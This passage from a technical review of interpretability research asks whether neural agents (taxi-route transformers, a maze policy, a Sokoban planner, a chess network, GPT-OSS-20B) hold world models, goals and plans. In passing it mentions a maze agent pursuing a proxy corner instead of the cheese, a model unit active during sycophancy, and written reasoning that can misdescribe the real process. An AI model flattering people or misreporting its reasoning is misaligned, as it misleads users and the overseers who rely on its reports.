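so *p* is 0.2. With enough questions of this sort, a researcher can work out the connections between variables too, including ones the agent never observes. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than perfect, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how widely results vary but not their average. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable, which is a very demanding condition, although Richens and Everitt expect that less robust agents must still learn part of the causal model.

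For equifinality, the most important restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Classifying an image meets this condition, but walking across a grid does not, because each move changes the agent's position. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents whose actions do affect their environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that its rules don't change. A goal can require a sequence of stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or allow either of two such sequences. Its depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that for every goal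 up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only how the agent would act for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ for which

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works with probability 0.8, the bound gives these maximum errors:

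| Depth *n* | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If *P* is 0.001, the error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability.

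The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the agent stands on an icy square, where a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8. The researcher, who doesn't know this figure, sets the goal of trying the move ten times, returning to the square each time, and succeeding either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent chooses which, and its actions show its choice. When *r* is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 0.68, so a perfect agent aims for more than seven. When *r* is 8, the chance of more than eight is 0.38, so it aims for at most eight. The researcher can conclude from this switch that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 tries, the agent would switch when *r* is 80, which narrows the range to between about 0.794 and 0.804. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

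The agent has to know the odds because of the bets. If it only had to visit a list of squares in order, it could look up the way to each one in turn without any idea how often its moves fail.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

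This requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can estimate the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether it works 60 or 99 per cent of the time.

Neither of these results covers ordinary equifinality. Reaching one green square from many starting squares is a goal of depth 1, however many moves it takes. The bound has *n* − 1 in the denominator, so it doesn't limit the error at depth 1, and the exemption covers only goals that the agent must reach in a single step. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent needs a world model to reach one end from many starts, though it may need one.

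The theorem also doesn't establish what form the model takes. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would work equally well on an enormous table of them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. This gives researchers a reason to look for the information in a network's activations, since the network computes its policy from them, but it doesn't establish Xu's conjectures about explicit optimisation and explicit goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the case where it doesn't.

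### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, written as compass directions. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets.

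Between new pairs of intersections, 97 per cent of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible. It can't have looked these up in a table of memorised routes, because it had seen at most 2.9 million of the about 21 million ordered pairs.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the transformers' outputs were consistent with any sensible map. Their compression test was based on the idea that a transformer should accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test covered routes that lead to different situations, where the transformer should accept the continuations that tell them apart. They also tested persistence by replacing some of the transformer's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

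| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The true map would score 1 throughout. The shortest-route transformer had high plasticity and almost no persistence, although nearly every next turn it proposed in ordinary rides was legal.

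Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map that each transformer's routes implied. Even the random-walk transformer's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They then took correct routes and added random errors at the rate at which this transformer made them. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the false streets in the transformer's map. They concluded that the transformers were very far from having recovered the real street map.

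### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Outputs alone cannot show whether a network has an inaccurate map or has an accurate one but repeatedly loses track of its position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk transformer's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there. Given a position and a legal turn, they could read off the correct next intersection 89 per cent of the time.

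The transformer also used this information. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the transformer's next turn was correct for that intersection, which never happened without the edit.

The transformer's errors came largely from losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the correct one becomes weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations were almost absent from training but much more common in the routes used to draw the strange map. The pattern for a wrong intersection could then become the most active, and the transformer would propose a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position.

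When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success under heavy detours, chosen to be as unhelpful as possible, rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so either the correction was imperfect or the detours also caused other problems. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the activations encoded the same intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The test was therefore misleading in at least some cases.

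The shortest-route transformer did much worse. Only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard, and the test for streets succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues' own probe found the right intersection in 91 per cent of examples, but an average over examples can be high just because a probe does well at busy intersections. This transformer did have a working compass, a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination and influences the turns.

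### Planets and board games

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked instead at how readily a network learns new tasks. They argued that a network that has learned how a domain works should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on the same workings.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A program that searched for a formula behind the transformer's predictions found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.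 A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the transformer's failure in its inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar problem. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to reproduce the board, the networks often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They seemed to group positions by their legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the random-walk taxi transformer, alongside its accurate map. The grouping even helped, because when the transformer mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the actual one too.

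### Whether these results conflict with the theorems

The theorems don't apply to the orbit transformer, because it takes no actions and has no goals. The transformer also shows that "world model" has more than one meaning. For Richens and colleagues, a world model only has to predict the next state accurately, and the transformer predicts the planets' next positions extremely well. Vafa and colleagues require the model to have learned the law that explains those positions, which the transformer had not.

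The taxi results don't contradict the theorems either. A ride to one destination is a goal of depth 1, where the bound doesn't limit the error. On a street map, a turn either leads to a given intersection or it doesn't, so every *P* is 0 or 1 and P(1 − P) is zero. At depth 2 or more, the bound therefore allows no error. A transformer that succeeded at every achievable two-stage goal in Manhattan would have to encode the exact street map. If the shortest-route transformer's choices do imply a false map, it must fail at some of these goals, which a researcher could check.

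The comparison between transformers supports the idea behind the theorems, that an agent has to learn more about its environment to cope with more varied demands. The random-walk transformer had a better map and much more persistence than the shortest-route transformer. It was also larger and was trained on far more data, but those differences are probably not the main reason for its advantages. Vafa and colleagues trained another equally large transformer on 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and only 17.1 per cent of its intersections met Beckmann and colleagues' standard.

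The shortest-route transformer is still a counterexample to the simple claim that an agent needs an accurate map to reach its goals reliably. It used directional information and an inaccurate map to navigate between pairs of intersections it had not seen in training, usually by the shortest route. This worked only if it was not forced to take a wrong turn.

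## Mechanisms found in networks that navigate and play games

The taxi transformers learned to navigate by predicting the next turn in recorded routes. In reinforcement learning, a network instead tries actions and receives rewards for good results, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Nothing in this method puts a goal, a map or a plan inside the network.

### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goal of a network that steers an agent through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in a picture. The layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, in which each number corresponds to a place in the maze.

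Langosco and colleagues had trained this network with the cheese always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, and it reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Three distances predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which had an effect even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This distance wouldn't affect an agent that simply took the best route to the cheese, because the agent has to go around walls.

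A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, and in 11 of them the highest activations mark the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. So the channels influence the agent largely by indicating where the cheese is, but they seem to carry other information too.

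A second test gave weaker support. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, replacing the channels changed the probabilities of the moves by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 per cent when its place was random. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the first figure should be close to zero, but it was higher than the 0.60 per cent for 11 other channels chosen at random. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves.

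They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean probability of the right move along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with a 0.695 chance of the right move at every step, an agent would complete a ten-move route without a mistake less than 3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked worst for squares far from the agent's usual path to the top right.

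In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that change. The agent then often ignored the cheese. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent seek the cheese more. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, which suggests that the edit stopped the network from detecting the cheese and did not alter any preference for it.

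These results explain why the agent's destination changes when the cheese moves, but not how the agent gets there. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square, and the network has to work out the first step of that route from the picture. Mini and colleagues did not trace how. The network may combine the target with local rules about walls and openings, or it may compute more of the route than anyone has found. It repeats this computation for every move, because its activations depend only on the current picture.

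### Probing for plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by trapping a box in a corner. An agent that solves the puzzle from many starting positions must therefore avoid the many positions from which it can no longer be solved.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such tasks, called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its usual version has three convolutional layers with memory and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a "tick". The designers gave it no program for predicting the effects of its moves, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it first received the opening position ten times, which gave it extra time to compute.

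Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an agent's plans in its activations. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either probe could also output "never". The probes' only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet they did far better than similar probes given the board. The correct outputs depend on what the agent does later, so the activations contained information about its future moves.

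The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the first few ticks, several routes at a time grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. Some routes also disappeared. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor where it would block the agent from reaching another box and target. A longer route replaced this one over the next few ticks. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one of them then got a route to a different target.

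These examples came from levels that the researchers had designed to show such behaviour. A more systematic test used levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it can never get into the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three forced waiting steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if a route has to grow back from the far end to the entrance before it can affect the first push.

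To test whether the agent's plans controlled its moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same destination. They altered the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route, and added the direction of the first step along the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for these interventions and for random edits of about the same size.

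| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own path, random edit | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Route of a box, random edit | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results are good evidence that the agent uses these activations to choose its moves. But the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment does not show that the network would keep to a new plan after a single edit. The 200 levels of each kind were also made by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

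Bush and colleagues tested persistence directly by adding and removing real walls. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the network planned another. When a wall vanished and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. If so, the agent would reliably get round an obstacle but sometimes miss a shorter route.

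### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Probes can find a plan without showing what produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of another DRC network's planning procedure from its weights. The network had been trained on two billion moves.

They could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are what they call path channels. For instance, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store a plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

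When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended 86 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

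The routes grow because the kernels pass activation from each square to its neighbours. A much simplified version of the rule for a row of squares is

R′(x) = wR(x − 1) + wR(x + 1) + s(x) − vD(x)

where R(x) is the "box right" activation at square *x*, and R′(x) is its value after the next update. The terms do the following:

- wR(x − 1) extends a route forwards. If a box will leave the previous square to the right, it will arrive at *x* and may continue.
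- wR(x + 1) extends a route backwards. If a box will leave the next square to the right, it may have come from *x*.
- s(x) comes from the board. It starts routes near boxes and targets, and it is negative at walls, which stops routes from running through them.
- vD(x) is competition from another direction, here "box down". The directions suppress each other at a square until the strongest wins.

The real network has rules like this for all four directions, and further steps that keep the activations within limits. It also has connections that let a route turn a corner, but these are weaker than the connections along a straight line, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it. The same connections can also shorten a route. If the activation at one end becomes negative, the negative value spreads square by square along the rest of the route.

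### From a first guess to a revised plan

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 by 20 level with a box, a target and a tempting dead end.

1. One route starts at the box and grows forwards. Another starts at the target and grows backwards.
2. The backward route reaches a junction. It can continue upwards, which would mean that the box comes down to the junction, or it can turn left, which would mean that the box arrives from the left. The straight connection is stronger, so "box down" wins and suppresses "box right" at the junction.
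3. The route continues up to a wall, turns, and runs into another wall. This first guess doesn't lead back to the box.
4. The second wall produces a strong negative activation in the "box right" channel. The negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it as far as the junction.
5. "Box down" is now too weak to suppress "box right" at the junction. The route grows to the left, meets the one coming from the box, and completes a workable plan. The network had this plan by step 28.

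The researchers then repeated the run but forced the activations at the walls near the dead end to be positive. The network kept its first guess and planned to push the box through a wall. The researchers also tried this in 512 other levels, when part of a plan was about to fade beside a square with a negative activation. Making that activation positive kept the plan in place in 85 per cent of cases for the channels that cover later moves, and in 49 per cent for those that cover the next few moves. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as in the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

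This is a real search. The maze program numbers the squares outwards from the goal and so never has to abandon a route, whereas the network follows a promising direction and backtracks if it fails. The network also appears to keep no record of a route's length. It usually selects short routes because their two ends meet first, and the competition then removes the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly finished routes already in its memory. One was 13 squares long in total and the other 7, but each had two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares unfilled on the longer route, it chose the shorter one. Saying that the agent prefers the shortest route therefore describes its behaviour in ordinary levels accurately but is wrong about how it chooses.

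### Bigger boards and other gaps

The explanation also predicts a kind of failure. The network learned on 10 by 10 boards, where routes are short. If each square passed on 90 per cent of its activation, 35 per cent would be left after ten squares and only 4 per cent after thirty, so a long route could fade before its ends met. The real network fails in much this way. It solves a zigzag level of up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, and it solves the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. (The network's output stage only fits the original board, so on larger boards a small probe chose the moves.)

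Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 kept the routes active for longer. The network then solved the zigzag level up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used the explanation to decide what to change. However, the routes still faded on much larger boards, and when the researchers increased the weights further, the plan sometimes got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

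Taufeeque and colleagues believe this is the most detailed description anyone has given of a network this complex. They could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks of the same design, but a different design might well learn another method.

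They also claim the network shows that an agent can learn to pursue a goal by internal optimisation (mesa-optimisation). The claim is plausible, since the network compares routes and discards those that fail, which is close to the explicit optimisation in Mark Xu's conjectures. It is less clear that the network has the kind of explicit goal he described. Its activations mark where the targets are, but it pushes boxes onto them because of how its kernels start and join routes. An engineer could probably change where the network represents a target by editing the activations, but could not make the agent keep boxes off the targets by changing a single stored goal.

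The most important feature of the explanation for equifinality is that the kernels are the same at every square, so an account of how one square affects its neighbours applies to every level, including untried ones. Denis Walsh's claim that a mechanistic explanation leaves something out is hardest to defend when the explanation is this general. But the explanation does not prove that the plan will succeed. In bubble sort, the falling number of pairs in the wrong order guarantees a sorted list, but nobody has found a quantity that guarantees a solved Sokoban level.

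### Look-ahead in chess

A chess player has to reach checkmate from an enormous number of positions while an opponent interferes at every other move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a program that searches through possible moves, but the paper examined the network alone, which receives a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Without the search program, the network still had a rating of more than 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

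The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. It was trained to predict the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had carried out, without doing a search itself. It could have done this by recognising familiar patterns or by working out future moves.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They made a small change to each position that affected the network's choice much more than the weaker version's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the network's run on the original position,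 one square at a time.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move ends, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50 per cent into 37 per cent.

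The researchers also found part of the route this information takes. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions, which in this network are squares. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When the researchers set the number controlling this transfer to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

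Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. "Knight heads", for example, connect squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

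The choice of puzzles may make look-ahead seem more common than it is. The study used difficult positions with one best line of play, and kept only those that the network solved. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The study did not establish how the network calculates the later moves, or whether it compares different lines of play.

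Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers several possible sequences of moves. Cruz also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors (general preferences from training) override look-ahead. If so, finding a mechanism that could produce the right move is not enough to predict that the network will play it.

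### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

All three networks reach a certain kind of end from many starting positions and can choose a new move when the situation changes. An onlooker could describe each of them as choosing moves that lead to its goal. But their mechanisms differ, so interventions on them have different effects. Editing the cheese channels changes where the maze agent goes. Editing the path channels changes how the Sokoban agent gets a box to a target, but not necessarily which target. Patching the square of a future move makes Leela more likely to miss a win, but does not give it a different goal.

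The networks also differ in what they carry from one move to the next. The maze network and Leela start again from the current position at each move, so they can respond to an interruption without having to detect it. The Sokoban network keeps its plan and has to revise it. Keeping the plan lets the network continue a calculation over several moves, but it may also be why the network sometimes follows an old route after a shorter one has opened.

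Only the Sokoban explanation covers most of the process that leads from the target to the move, so it explains much of why different runs converge. In the maze network, researchers have found a representation of the target but not the method the network uses to reach it. In Leela, they have found some of the steps that connect a future move to the present one, mainly in positions where the network plays well. For these two networks, a description of the goal still predicts behaviour in many new positions that the known mechanism does not cover, although the maze agent's trips to an empty corner show that the obvious description can be wrong.

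## Goals and plans inside language models

Researchers who studied the maze and Sokoban networks knew roughly which goal to look for, because each network had only one task. A language model may have a different goal with every prompt. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text may serve an aim set by the prompt, such as writing a rhyme, or one from training, such as pleasing whoever scores the answers.

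### What would count as finding a goal

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to find a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". An attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of 0.3. Propositional interpretability means working out these attitudes from a system's internals and, where necessary, its surroundings.

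Chalmers would like a "thought log" that records which propositions an AI system represents and its attitude to each, such as believing it or having it as a goal. Concepts alone are ambiguous, since a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, the judgement, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat's, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

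Philosophers mainly explain what an internal state represents by either the information it carries, meaning what it correlates with, or its use, meaning what it causes. On the classic principle for goals, which concerns use, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Anyone looking for a goal therefore has to look for beliefs too. An agent that walks away from the green square may be avoiding it, or may be trying to reach it but be wrong about where it is.

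Chalmers thinks the current methods are better suited to finding beliefs than goals. A researcher can train a probe to detect whether a network represents a black tile on a certain square of an Othello board, because the right answers can be read off the board. Nobody has a similar list of right answers for a language model's goals. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem. These are small networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few units out of millions, and many of the units match recognisable concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, one unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Another unit was active when the model was sycophantic, but a model can flatter people without having flattery as its goal. The model's written reasoning may mention goals directly, but it can misdescribe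 the process that produced the answer.

Chalmers's case for explaining AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals is close to the modest version of the argument from equifinality. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but thinks it may miss generalisations that beliefs and goals capture.

### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for beliefs and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a grid drawn in text, with one token per square, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly in writing and then chose one move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from completely open to mazes without loops.

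The model made the best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It always made the best move on open grids, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid (exchanging its rows and columns), or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Such a test would have revealed the maze agent's tendency to go to the top right corner.

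Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. If the key had no effect on the choice of route, this figure should be about half.

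Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. A simpler possibility is that the detours come partly from the prompt for these grids, which stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door.

When parts of the grid stayed hidden until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. So did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time. Their written reasoning was mostly about the next step and hardly ever mentioned earlier ones. Neither model did well on this test of persistence, although newer models may do better.

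### A decoded map

A wrong move can come from a false belief about the grid, and purely behavioural measures cannot detect this. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe took these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe was right up to 75.7 per cent of the time on grids 11 squares wide, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe.

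The decoded map was blurred. The probe labelled several squares near the goal as the goal, and it often missed walls. Its most likely position for the agent or the goal was still less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After the model finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a different probe's accuracy in predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the choice of a move.

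The activations also contained some trace of longer plans. Before the model began reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a baseline that takes this into account would be fairer.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. The figures are percentages.

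| Grid width | Moves right on true grid | Moves right on decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

The last column averages 57.9 per cent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a large share of the model's mistakes come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

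### The chance rate

The figure of 57.9 per cent means little without a chance rate, and the paper doesn't give one. One move in four, or 25 per cent, would be the wrong comparison, because the figure covers only moves that were wrong on the true grid and because more than one move can be best. Let T be the set of best moves on the true grid and D the set of best moves on the decoded map. If the model picked its wrong moves at random, the share that happened to be right on the decoded map would be

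|D outside T| / (4 − |T|)

Suppose the goal is above and to the right of the agent on an open grid, so the best moves are "up" and "right" and the wrong moves are "left" and "down". If the decoded map puts the goal above and to the left, its best moves are "up" and "left", so half of the wrong moves are best on the decoded map. If the decoded map has the same best moves as the real grid, none of the wrong moves are best on it. In a corridor, an agent that never walks into walls can make only one mistake, turning back, so a decoded map whose best move is opposite to the correct one will always match the mistake.

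The correct chance rate is therefore an average over the situations in which the model went wrong, and it could be well above or below 25 per cent. A good control would start with the true grid, move the agent and the goal by as much as the probe misplaces them but in random directions, and count how many of the model's mistaken moves would be correct on the altered grid. Only the excess over that count would be evidence that the model acted on the map the probe found.

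The table gives another reason for doubt. If the model chose its moves using the decoded map, the moves should fit that map better than the true grid, but at every grid size they fit it worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably. On the smallest grids, 86.6 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one. The model evidently had better information than the probe extracted. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did, but more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

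### Information without a demonstrated use

Even if the decoded map were perfect, the model might not use it. The prompt contains the whole grid, so the activations after it could encode a map as a by-product while the model chose its moves from the text without using the map.

To test whether the model used these activations to choose a move, Arghal and colleagues paired 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. They then patched activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, even at the tokens for the squares that differed. The move changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

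Neither of the successful patches isolates the map that the probe decoded. One replaces every layer's activations for the text of the grid, which is much the same as showing the model the other grid. The other replaces every layer's activations just before the answer, including those of the last layer, from which the model computes its next token, so the answer has to change. The failed patches don't rule the map out, though, because other layers may hold the same information and compensate for a change in one. The map meets the first condition of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test for a representation, since a probe can read it, but the experiments have not shown that it meets the other two.

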